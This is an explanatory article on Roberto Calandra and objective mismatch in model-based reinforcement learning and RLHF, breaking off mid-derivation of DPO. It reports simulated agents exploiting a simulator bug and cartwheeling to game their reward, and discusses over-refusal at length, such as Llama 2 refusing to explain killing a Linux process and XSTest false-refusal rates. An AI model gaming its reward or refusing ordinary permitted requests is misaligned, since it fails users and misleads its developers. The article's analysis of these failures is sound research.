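# Roberto Calandra on objective mismatch and the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback

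## Roberto Calandra and the idea of objective mismatch

Objective mismatch arises in machine learning when engineers train one component of a system on one objective and hope that a second, often uncorrelated, measure will also improve. The component can keep getting better at its own task while the whole system fails to improve or gets worse. Roberto Calandra, a professor of robotics and machine learning at the Technical University of Dresden (TU Dresden) in Germany, is one of the four researchers who named the problem. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found it in programs that learn to control simulated machines. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) then argued that it also limits chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers train them on people's judgements of answers, a method called reinforcement learning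 from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a delivery company pays a mapmaker by the share of streets a map shows correctly, and its drivers use the map to plan their routes. One map of a city with 1,000 streets has ten mistakes, including the bridge that every van must cross to leave the depot. Another has a hundred mistakes, all in a suburb where the company has no customers. The first map earns a higher fee because it is 99 percent accurate and the second is only 90 percent accurate, but the drivers deliver more parcels with the second. Paying for accuracy was sensible, and correcting a street usually helps, but the fee counts all streets equally even though deliveries depend on a few of them.

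Goodhart's law is closely related to objective mismatch. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, quotes the law's popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strictly, the law describes a measure that was reliable until somebody tried to optimize it. The mapmaker's two measures differed from the start, which was enough to cause trouble without anyone gaming them. A system that exploits the gap will make the trouble worse.

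### Calandra's work and his collaboration with Lambert

Calandra is mainly a roboticist. He received his doctorate from TU Darmstadt in 2016 for work on Bayesian modeling for optimization and control in robotics, according to his staff page, TU Dresden's *Prof. Roberto Calandra*. (Bayesian methods track how uncertain a prediction is, which helps when a robot has to learn from few trials.) He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2018, then spent five years at Facebook AI Research, later Meta AI, where he founded a robotics lab. He has been a full professor in Dresden since March 2023. TU Dresden (2023) announced his post as Chair of Explainable Artificial Intelligence, but the current listing is TU Dresden's *Chair of Machine Learning for Robotics (CeTi)*, which fits his research better.

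Most of that research concerns touch. At Meta he worked on DIGIT, a high-resolution fingertip sensor for robots, which SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's AI teams are teaching robots to perceive the world through touch* (2021) covered. In 2024 the robotics society of the engineering association IEEE gave him an early-career award for "contributions to touch sensing, processing and its application to manipulation", according to TU Dresden's *Prof. Roberto Calandra Receives the Early Academic Career Award* (2024). One of his group's projects explores whether touch sensors can help doctors detect cancer early. The bibliographic database entry *Roberto Calandra* lists at least 80 papers between 2012 and 2025, so the one on RLHF is a small part of his output. It is linked to the rest by its funding, part of which came through CeTI, the Dresden research cluster on the "tactile internet" that he had joined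 that spring.

The argument about language models grew out of a long collaboration on robot control between Calandra and Nathan Lambert, the first author of both papers on objective mismatch. In 2020 Lambert was at Berkeley and his three co-authors, including Calandra, were at Facebook AI Research. By 2023 he had moved to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. In 2021 and 2022 he and Calandra wrote two papers with others on a related problem: a model that predicts one step ahead can become very inaccurate when a controller chains many predictions together, because each error carries into the next prediction. Both also contributed to a 2023 review of remedies for objective mismatch in robot learning, with Ran Wei as first author.

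Lambert also wrote about the theme alone in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a post for his newsletter, Interconnects. He distinguished two disconnects, one between the metaphors people use for RLHF and what the method does, and another between the objectives inside the optimization. The second is the subject of *The Alignment Ceiling*, which Lambert and Calandra posted on 31 October 2023 and revised in February 2024. Both the post and the paper draw on a talk about proxy objectives that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at a machine learning conference in the summer of 2023.

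In public Calandra has talked about robots. When he joined the Dresden cluster, he told CeTI that his goal was to make robots "(and other artificial agents) more intelligent and useful in our society". He said that people had already applied his decision-making algorithms to practical problems, and that he hoped robots with a better grasp of their surroundings would prove useful in medicine and agriculture. As a child he had read Isaac Asimov's robot stories and wondered whether such machines would ever exist, and he said he now wonders when they will. In a joint interview that CeTI summarized, he described how AI with a sense of touch could improve life for people with artificial limbs, while his colleague Frank Fitzek said that robots will complement workers and not replace them. Calandra's inaugural lecture, which TU Dresden (2024) announced for January of that year, was about making robots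 practical in everyday life. His July appearance on the Digital Pacemaker Podcast's *What is the next tangible breakthrough in robotics?* (2024) was about touch sensors and their uses in manufacturing, healthcare and online retail. The published accounts of these appearances contain nothing on AI risk or governance, and his known position on alignment is the technical one in his papers with Lambert.

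### Reinforcement learning and dynamics models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. The 2020 paper uses a standard exercise, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step the program reads the *state*, which is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. It then picks an *action*, a push to the left or right. A formula returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the pole stands upright near the middle of the track. The *policy* is the part of the program that chooses actions. Training aims to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole trial, which can mean accepting a low reward now to avoid a fall later.

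A program can find such a policy by trial and error alone, but it needs many trials, and on real hardware these cost time and broken parts. Model-based reinforcement learning saves trials by learning to predict first. It runs in a loop:

1. The machine acts, and the program records each state, the action it took and the state that came next.
2. From these records the program trains a *dynamics model*, a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and an action. In symbols, next state = f(state, action), where f is usually a neural network.
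3. To choose a move, a planner runs many candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the reward it can expect from each, and picks the best. The machine carries out the move, which supplies new records for the first step.

In the second step, the program adjusts the model without using the reward. It raises the model's log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model assigned to the outcomes that occurred. Every recorded transition counts, whether or not it is relevant to balancing a pole. Lambert and colleagues point out that a model can serve one task well without being accurate everywhere, and that a model that is accurate overall may still be too crude in the one region that decides the task, like the map with the faulty bridge.

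Calandra knew this kind of learning from his doctorate. TU Darmstadt's *Roberto Calandra* lists Marc Deisenroth as one of the two researchers he worked with there, and Deisenroth had co-written PILCO, a 2011 method that uses a dynamics model to learn control from very little data. In 2017 Calandra and several colleagues tuned a dynamics model directly for the performance of the controller that used it. In theory this removes the mismatch, though Lambert and colleagues report that methods of this type have been hard to scale to complex systems. In 2018 he co-wrote PETS, which trains its dynamics models on prediction in the usual way and was among the strongest methods of its day. When he, Lambert and their colleagues looked for the mismatch in 2020, they did so in PETS, so Calandra was examining a weakness in his own earlier work.

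### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A formula gives the reward in the pole task. Nobody has such a formula for a good answer to a question, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns those choices into a reward. The method has roots in control. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated control tasks in 2017, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then proceeds in three steps.

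First, developers collect comparisons. Workers read a prompt and two answers, then mark the better one, usually with detailed instructions on which styles or values to favor.

Second, the developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. It is typically a language model with an extra output for the score. For each comparison, training lowers the quantity

loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer)).

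If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a score of five means nothing by itself. (In the formula as Lambert and Calandra print it, the two scores have changed places. That would teach the network to favor the rejected answer and is evidently a slip.)

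Third, the developers optimize the policy, which in a chatbot is the language model that writes the answers. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 2023 that algorithm was most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method from earlier reinforcement learning. The reward model replaces the human workers in this loop and scores answers that none of them has seen.

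The description of the cart and pole fits the third step only loosely. The text so far can be treated as the state and the next token as the action, but the score arrives only once the answer is complete, and no further action follows, so in practice the whole answer counts as a single action. The developers have no physics to predict and instead have to learn the reward from data.

| | Cart and pole | Chatbot |
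|---|---|---|
| Policy | Planner that picks each push | Language model that writes each answer |
| Learned component that guides it | Dynamics model | Reward model |
| What engineers train that component on | Predicting the recorded next states | Agreeing with the workers' recorded choices |
| What they hope will improve | Balance of the pole | Usefulness of the answers |
| Where the reward comes from | A formula in the simulator | The reward model itself |

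The last row shows why the chatbot is the harder case. An engineer who suspects a mismatch in the cart's controller can run the cart and measure the true reward. With simulated machines, a researcher can also plot a dynamics model's accuracy against the reward it leads to, as Lambert and colleagues did in 2020 for 3,400 models. RLHF has no environment that returns a true reward, and Lambert and Calandra conclude that many remedies from robotics will not carry over directly. Developers have to judge a chatbot with separate evaluations, such as benchmarks or new human comparisons, and each one adds another objective that may diverge from the others.

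## Why a more accurate dynamics model can give worse control

Lambert and colleagues looked for the mismatch in PETS on two standard tasks, the cart and pole (cartpole) and the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, rewarded for forward speed.

### How PETS learns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) to learn control from few trials. PETS follows the usual loop of model-based reinforcement learning, beginning with a trial of random actions, but refines both prediction and planning.

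PETS trains five neural networks to predict the next state, where a simpler method would train one. Each network learns from its own random resample of the recorded transitions, in which some appear several times and others are missing. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state, with a mean and a variance. PETS retrains all five after each trial.

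To plan, PETS scores a set of candidate action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats. In the 2020 cartpole experiments, the planner drew 400 sequences of 25 actions, kept the best 40, and ran five rounds before each push. The machine carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the planner starts again from the new state.

Each network's variance captures randomness in the machine, and disagreement between the networks shows where data is scarce. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed one-eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model, and 1/125 as much as PPO. When Chua and colleagues tried simpler models, the single network that output one prediction did worst. Better models had improved control, so it was natural to keep improving prediction.

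### Two objectives

In each round PETS solves two optimization problems, which Lambert and colleagues write out separately:

Training: choose θ to maximize the sum of log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over all recorded transitions.

Control: choose the actions a_t, …, a_(t+T) to maximize the expected sum of r(s, a) over the steps from t to t+T.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, p_θ(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gives to the observed next state, T is how many steps the planner looks ahead, and r is the reward, which appears only in the control problem.

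The training objective is a sum over transitions, so small gains on unimportant transitions can outweigh large losses on important ones. Suppose a new model raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 on each of 990 transitions and lowers it by 5 on each of the ten in which the pole is about to fall. The total rises by 49, so the new model scores better on the training objective. But on those ten transitions it gives the true outcome about 1/150 of the probability the old model did, and the planner may well drop the pole.

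The practice of training dynamics models for accuracy comes from system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models of machines to measurements. Engineers put the machine through movements that cover all its states and actions, collect practically unlimited data, and fit one model for any later task. Accuracy is a safe target under those conditions because the model will be right in any state the controller reaches.

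Model-based reinforcement learning does not meet those conditions. It is meant to need few trials, and its data come mostly from the paths the machine takes toward its goal. Full coverage is also impractical for all but the simplest machines. For cartpole, Lambert and colleagues could use a grid of 16,807 points, with seven values for each of four state quantities and the push. An equally fine grid for the half-cheetah, with 18 state quantities and six motors, would need about 2 × 10^20 points, so they sampled 200,000 at random. Extra coverage can even do harm. When they added up to 20,000 random transitions irrelevant to the task to the cartpole data, learning eventually slowed because the network used capacity to fit them.

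### What the 2020 experiments found

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. They measured each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of dataset: expert data from high-reward runs, on-policy data from PETS's own successful trials, and data from across the whole state space. They then ran the controller with each model for ten trials and averaged the reward. The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward.

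| Dataset used to score accuracy | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest of the six correlations, read as an ordinary linear correlation, accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. If accuracy determined performance, all six would be close to 1. Lambert and colleagues say that accuracy and reward are linked on expert data, and that the link breaks down as the data cover more of the state space. Cartpole fits that description, but the half-cheetah does not, since its weakest correlation is on the expert data. The half-cheetah models fall into two clusters on that data, which the paper relates to early trials in which the cheetah failed and could not recover.

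The correlation is weak partly because of how they measured accuracy. The usual score is computed on small batches of shuffled single transitions, where one outlier can dominate. In an appendix, they scored the half-cheetah models on unbroken stretches of a trajectory, and the on-policy correlation rose from 0.49 (the main text gives 0.46 for the same plot) to 0.63. Larger shuffled batches alone gave 0.54. On cartpole, the correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.36. A score closer to how the planner uses the model therefore helps, but much of the mismatch remains.

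Two further experiments show that a more accurate model can make control worse, which the weak correlation between accuracy and reward does not show by itself. In one, Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on the grid data and tested the controller after each epoch, or pass through the data. With the probabilistic networks, reward peaked and then declined, while the error on held-out data was still shrinking slowly at epoch 500. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have given a worse controller. The model's predictions for the states that PETS visits began to worsen before the reward fell, so the team thinks the problem may be preventable in simple tasks.

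The other experiment was an attack on a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. The team searched for small changes to the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any drop in log-likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the log-likelihood rose slightly. The plans from the two models looked alike except for a peak at one time step. This proves that a model can have a good accuracy score and still give bad control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the team searched for one deliberately and attacked only one model.

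### Weighting the data toward the task

Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to weight each transition's contribution to the training loss by c·e^(−d), where d is the transition's distance from the nearest point on an optimal trajectory and c is a constant. With c = 1, a transition on the trajectory gets full weight, one at distance 1 gets 37 percent and one at distance 3 gets 5 percent. The network then uses most of its capacity to model the states that a good controller passes through.

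On cartpole, this improved control when the training set was small, but results varied more with larger sets. Training only on points very near the optimal trajectory hurt performance, because the planner has some randomness and strays from that trajectory, so the model has to be usable away from it too.

The method is hard to use because it needs the optimal trajectory in advance. In the experiment, Calandra and his colleagues measured distances from a 200-step expert run, but a program that already had such a run would have little left to learn. Weighting each transition by its reward would avoid this problem, but they expected it to concentrate the model on states near the goal and neglect the route there. They left open a version that estimates the trajectory and the weights together during learning.

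The evidence comes from two simulated tasks and one algorithm. The epoch-by-epoch test and the attack used only cartpole. Lambert and colleagues called the work "an initial exploration" and named two other algorithms researchers should measure the effect in.

### Compounding errors, and returns as the target

One-step accuracy is also misleading because errors compound over a chain of predictions. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) studies when these errors grow too large. In the simplest linear system, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds a new error δ. If ρ is below 1, the accumulated error levels off at δ/(1 − ρ), which is 2δ for ρ = 0.5 and 100δ for ρ = 0.99. If ρ is above 1, the error grows without limit.

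Their experiments on a three-variable system followed this pattern. For stable systems, with ρ well below 1, errors rose over a short horizon and then settled. As ρ approached 1, accuracy deteriorated quickly, and beyond 1, where systems are unstable, the errors grew too fast to plot. Balancing tasks such as cartpole are unstable by nature. The machine's own dynamics affected the errors more than the network's design or training did, so the damage from a given one-step error is hard to predict without knowing the machine. When errors did settle, the predictions had often already become useless for control. The study did not measure control itself, which matters because a "model" that always predicts zero scored well on long-range error even though no controller could use it.

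Engineers can also tune a system without using the accuracy score. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, including Lambert and Calandra, automated the choice of settings such as the learning rate and the planning horizon in PETS. Citing the 2020 result, they tuned for the average return (total reward) of the last three trials rather than for model loss. Tuning produced 1.5 to 2 times the return of expert-chosen settings on the hopper, a one-legged robot, and about ten times the return on the half-cheetah. They did not test tuning for model loss as a comparison, so the gains show that tuning helps but not how much the choice of target contributed.

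In the half-cheetah task, there was also a gap between the reward and what the engineers wanted. Some agents learned to cartwheel because it was faster than running, and some runs exploited a bug that let speed increase until the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. Tuning for reward removes the gap between the model's score and the reward, but it leaves any gap between the reward and what the engineers wanted. That second gap is the harder problem when the reward is itself a learned model, as in RLHF.

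### Does accuracy not guarantee good control?

A known theorem appears to contradict the 2020 findings, because it limits how far a model's errors can mislead a planner. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the survey that Calandra co-wrote, give it as the usual justification for training on likelihood. In slightly simplified notation:

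|predicted return − true return| ≤ [√2·γ·R / (1 − γ)²]·√ε_model + [2√2·γ·R / (1 − γ)²]·√ε_policy

R is the largest reward possible in one step. The discount γ makes later rewards count less, weighting a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The model error ε_model is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true next-state distribution and the model's, on the states and actions in the data. The term ε_policy limits how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. As ε_model and ε_policy go to zero, the predicted return becomes exact.

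The problem is the size of the multipliers. With a discount of 0.99 and a model error of 0.001, the first term alone is about 443R. But at that discount the weights on all future rewards add up to 100, so any return lies between −100R and 100R, and no two returns can differ by more than 200R. The theorem's bound therefore rules nothing out. The model error would have to fall to about 0.0002 before the first term dropped below 200R, and to about 0.000002 before it reached 20R. With a discount of 0.9, the same error of 0.001 gives about 4R against a largest possible gap of 20R, so the guarantee is informative when the planner gives little weight to distant rewards.

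Wei and colleagues also note that in a complex environment the model error may never approach zero, even with unlimited data, if the network cannot represent the true dynamics. They add that keeping the new policy close to the old one conflicts with improving it quickly. And the theorem does not rank models, so two models can both satisfy it while the less accurate one gives better control.

The objection is right that a bad enough model ruins control. In the tuning study, poor settings for model training often left the half-cheetah with almost no reward, whereas poor planner settings usually still gave mediocre results. Improving accuracy seems to matter most when the model is poor.

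### Four families of remedy

Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that proposed solutions, and sorted them into four families:

- **Distribution correction** gives more weight to the training data that matter for the current policy, and updates the weights as the policy changes, so it needs no optimal trajectory in advance.
- **Control-as-inference** treats learning the model and choosing the actions as one probability problem, which asks what a trajectory would look like if the agent succeeded.
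- **Value-equivalence** trains the model to predict states of the right value, meaning the reward to expect from there on, even if their other features are wrong.
- **Differentiable planning** turns the planner into a program through which training can pass a signal, so that the final result of the plan adjusts the model directly.

Value-equivalence has attracted the most work. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes a typical loss, which compares the expected value of the model's predicted next states with the value of the states that actually followed. If two states are equally good for the cart, the loss does not penalize a model for confusing them. A model with zero loss can replace the real environment when the program updates its value estimates. But those estimates are also learned, and they can be badly wrong early in training.

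In several of the experiments Wei and colleagues review, such methods beat ordinary likelihood training when the network was small or the state contained irrelevant variables. In one comparison with large networks, the two approaches reached similar solutions. This fits the idea that mismatch hurts most when a model cannot learn everything. However, a model that is accurate only where its current task requires may transfer poorly to another task. Engineers will also find it harder to inspect, because a departure from reality may be an error or may be what makes the controller work.

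### Where the problem stands in 2026

The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists objective mismatch as an open challenge and concludes that "a general solution remains elusive". Researchers now usually call dynamics models "world models", and many of these predict images or a compressed internal representation. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that the common practice of scoring them on visual quality repeats the same mistake.

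In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, the most careful recent test, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a world model that predicts its own internal code, and tested its planning after each epoch. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut prediction error by 32 percent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. Error kept falling over epochs 1 to 5, but its correlation with success across those 15 checkpoints was −0.010. Success from starting positions that were rare in the training data also rose after one epoch, from 80 to 89 percent, and then stopped rising, so the task had not simply become too easy. In a navigation task, a 93 percent cut in error brought no detectable gain. Cheung and He acknowledge that a single evaluation in this design cannot detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they could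 have missed small benefits from the later epochs.

They found a plateau, but the decline that Lambert and colleagues saw in 2020 has also reappeared. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, prediction error kept falling, even for predictions several steps ahead, while the controller's return could rise, peak and then collapse. Earlier versions claimed that a score computed without running the controller could identify the good checkpoints. The current version revises that claim, so engineers are left with the more resource-intensive method of testing each model by running the controller.

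The evidence is mixed for agents built on language models. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained agents to predict the outcomes of their actions, and gave some of them mismatched outcomes as targets. Those agents predicted much less accurately but still did substantially better than agents without the training, so better prediction cannot explain all of the benefit. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) found a clearer benefit. A world model predicted the result of each candidate action, and a separate critic estimated how good each result was. Choosing actions this way scored 61.7 percent with an untrained world model and 66.4 percent with one trained on prediction. Using the true results instead of predictions scored 70.4 percent, but this fell to 65.3 percent when the critic saw an outdated list of available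 actions, as it did with the model's predictions. This suggests that much of the remaining gap came from the lack of an up-to-date list, and that predicting the rest of each result more accurately would have added little.

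## The Alignment Ceiling: three links that can fail in RLHF

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. Its plot of policy training against later evaluation is a sketch of what a mismatch would look like, not measured data. Lambert and Calandra base their argument on problems that other researchers had found in chatbots and on the comparison with robot learning.

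Lambert and Calandra claim that RLHF will not deliver its potential benefits unless researchers solve the mismatch. The "ceiling" in the title is therefore a limit that can be raised, and much of the paper proposes ways to raise it. The word appears nowhere else in the paper, which defines no level of performance that RLHF cannot exceed.

In robot learning, the mismatch was between the dynamics model and the controller. RLHF has three parts that developers design separately: the reward model, the policy, and the evaluations they use to judge the finished chatbot. The link between each pair depends on an assumption that can fail. Developers assume that a rising reward means a better policy, that a network trained to predict preferences provides a suitable reward, and that their evaluations cover what users will do.

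Lambert and Calandra list symptoms that were familiar to ChatGPT users in 2023: long-winded answers, hedging, self-doubt, repeated phrases and refusals. They also count the need for prompting tricks such as "take a deep breath" as a symptom, and expect that need to disappear once researchers solve the mismatch. This claim is less convincing, since telling a model to think step by step also helped models trained without RLHF.

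### What the reward model learns

The reward model's loss comes from a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores, written r, into a probability:

P(chosen answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Lambert and Calandra print the formula with the scores in the wrong order. The error is harmless because no later step of their argument uses the formula, and one of the works they cite for it, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has the order right.

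Minimizing this loss maximizes the likelihood of the workers' recorded choices, so the reward model has the same kind of objective as a dynamics model. It also has the same weakness, that every comparison counts equally, whether or not it resembles anything the policy will later write. Meta's researchers modified the loss for their Llama 2 chatbot to require a larger gap between the scores when workers had marked one answer as significantly better (*Llama 2*, 2023). This teaches the reward model how strong a preference was, but not how much it will matter to users.

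### The reward model and the policy

Developers assume that whatever raises the reward model's score also improves the answers. This fails when the reward model overvalues some feature, such as a safety warning, because training then makes the policy produce that feature too often. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is a probable example. OpenAI had instructed its workers to reward humility about the limits of a model's knowledge, and the trained model hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the reward model had picked up the workers' preference for hedging.

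The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The policy then maximizes

reward model's score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model learned. But a useful change costs as much as a harmful one if both move the policy equally far.

Lambert and Calandra also criticize how developers choose between training runs. Reinforcement learning on large models is unstable, so developers use extra computing power to look for runs in which the reward climbs steadily. This means they select runs by the reward, which is the measure in doubt. A reward model may be bad if high scores are easy to reach, and the better test is whether its scores correlate with later evaluations. Lambert and Calandra call getting this link right central to RLHF. Developers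 control both sides of it and can change the reward model, the penalty or the algorithm.

### The reward model and the evaluations

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers wrote that, all else being equal, a better reward model directly produces a better chatbot. Lambert and Calandra point out that accuracy was often only 60 to 75 percent, and suggest that the reasons for the shortfall could reveal sources of mismatch.

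Much of the shortfall probably comes from disagreement between people, so an accuracy of 70 percent can be close to the best possible. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of workers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent of the choices of other workers. The workers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. At that rate, if workers judged independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single worker's choice only 73 to 84 percent of the time. Meta's helpfulness model was right in 80.7 percent of cases where workers had called one answer significantly better, and in 54.7 percent where they saw almost no difference.

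Even an accurate reward model can fail, because the comparisons it learns from may reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's workers put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but for the final evaluation, researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A reward model could predict every training comparison correctly and still favor answers that lose in the evaluation. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". In the 2023 paper, he and Calandra call the match between the reward and the chatbot's intended use central to solving the problem, and note that few researchers had studied it.

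### The policy and the evaluations

To check this link, developers can save copies of the policy during training, run an evaluation on each, and plot the results against the reward. A mismatch appears when the reward keeps rising while the evaluation results stall or fall. Lambert and Calandra consider this the easiest link to plot and the smallest contributor to the problem. They do not expect developers to train on the evaluations directly. That might be possible in robotics with a differentiable simulator, which lets training pass a signal back from the result, but RLHF is too complex for it.

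The low ranking makes sense if the evaluation is sound, because a bad result then points to a fault in the reward model or the training. But an evaluation can omit things that users do. Meta's main human test of Llama 2's helpfulness used about 4,000 prompts, and Meta's researchers acknowledged that none involved coding or reasoning. A plot against the results of that test could not have revealed a problem with programming questions, and one of the model's best-known failures was on such a question.

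### Llama 2 and the Linux process

In the Linux operating system, "killing" a process means stopping a running program. When a user asked Llama 2's chat model how to do this, it refused to give advice on harming "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert and Calandra use the exchange as a prominent example of problems that stem from objective mismatch, and Lambert reprints it in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

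Meta's design may explain the refusal. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The policy normally received the helpfulness score, but the safety score replaced it if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15. If the safety model gave a useful answer a low score because of the word "kill", the policy would have received that low score however helpful the answer was. At the 0.15 threshold, 11 percent of the answers that the safety model flagged as unsafe in Meta's test were safe. This explanation is an inference from the design, since Meta did not trace the refusal to its cause.

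Meta's measurements support the argument better than the anecdote does. Meta trained six versions of the model, varying the amount of safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. The mean helpfulness score stayed constant, but false refusals became more common. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. It did so far more often on 210 borderline prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. One wrong refusal in 2,000 barely changes an average, so the problem could not be seen in the mean reward. Similarly, small gains on 990 transitions can outweigh large losses on the ten that determine whether the pole falls. However, Meta appears to have used its supervised training recipe in this experiment, so the refusals may have come from imitating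 example answers, without any optimization against a reward model.

Refusals also depended on how the model was deployed. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked the largest Llama 2 chat model 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. It fully refused 38 percent and partly refused another 21.6 percent. When they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta had originally supplied, full refusals fell to 14 percent and partial ones to 15.6 percent. The network was the same in both tests, so the instructions caused many of the refusals. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF, fully refused only 6.4 percent of the safe questions and still refused all but one of 200 unsafe ones.

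Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause is lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. If "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous requests in the safety data, the model could have learned to refuse requests containing that word, regardless of the rest of the sentence. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

Lexical overfitting is not objective mismatch in the strict sense. A worker who saw both answers would presumably have preferred the one that explained the command, so the training objective was right for this case, but the data had too few cases like it. Lambert and Calandra use the term more broadly, to include the gap between the training comparisons and what real users ask. They argue that it covers both causes that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed for failures of safety training, "competing objectives" and "mismatched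 generalization". This broader definition is less useful for diagnosing a particular failure because it fits so many.

Developers have since reduced such refusals by changing the training data. For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts to both its supervised examples and its preference comparisons (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The wording of the examples also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples containing only a statement of refusal. The model complied with 48 percent of XSTest's safe prompts after 256 examples and with 16 percent after 2,048. When the examples gave only the reasons for refusing, it complied with 71 to 75 percent of the safe prompts after 256 to 1,024 examples, and with at most 6 percent of harmful prompts.

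Lambert now puts less blame on the training method. In his textbook, he calls it inaccurate to attribute the refusals to RLHF itself, because the developers' guidelines for the data and the system prompt also shaped them. In *Lecture 9*, he attributes them largely to an overly cautious period in the field and adds that the story faded very fast. The Linux case is good evidence that an average reward can hide a failure that users notice, but weak evidence for a lasting limit on RLHF.

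### How far the comparison with robots holds

In both fields, engineers train a component to fit recorded data and then use an optimizer to search for whatever the component scores highly. The search can lead to states or answers that are rare in the data, where the component is least reliable.

The comparison does not hold for the reward, because RLHF has no true reward to check the learned one against. The reward model defines what counts as good, so its errors change the goal.

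A true reward may not exist in the form that RLHF needs. Lambert notes in his lecture that preferences drift over time, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model that gives each answer a single score will get at least one of these choices wrong, however much data it has.

In RLHF, a chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action, so the reward model's errors do not compound from step to step as a dynamics model's do. Lambert and Calandra see a closer parallel to one-step prediction in the language model's original training, which teaches it to predict one token at a time, although almost all evaluations are of whole answers. InstructGPT is an example of this second mismatch. OpenAI's researchers trained it on example answers for 16 passes through the data. Its loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after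 one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Lambert and Calandra consider this mismatch less important than the one in RLHF, because engineers treat the reward as a direct measure of how good the chatbot is.

### What direct preference optimization removes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of a high reward minus β times the KL divergence. For any reward r, a known formula gives the policy that best meets this goal:

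π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Answers with a high reward become more probable than they were, and a smaller β makes the change larger. Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can also run backwards, from the policy to the reward:

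r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

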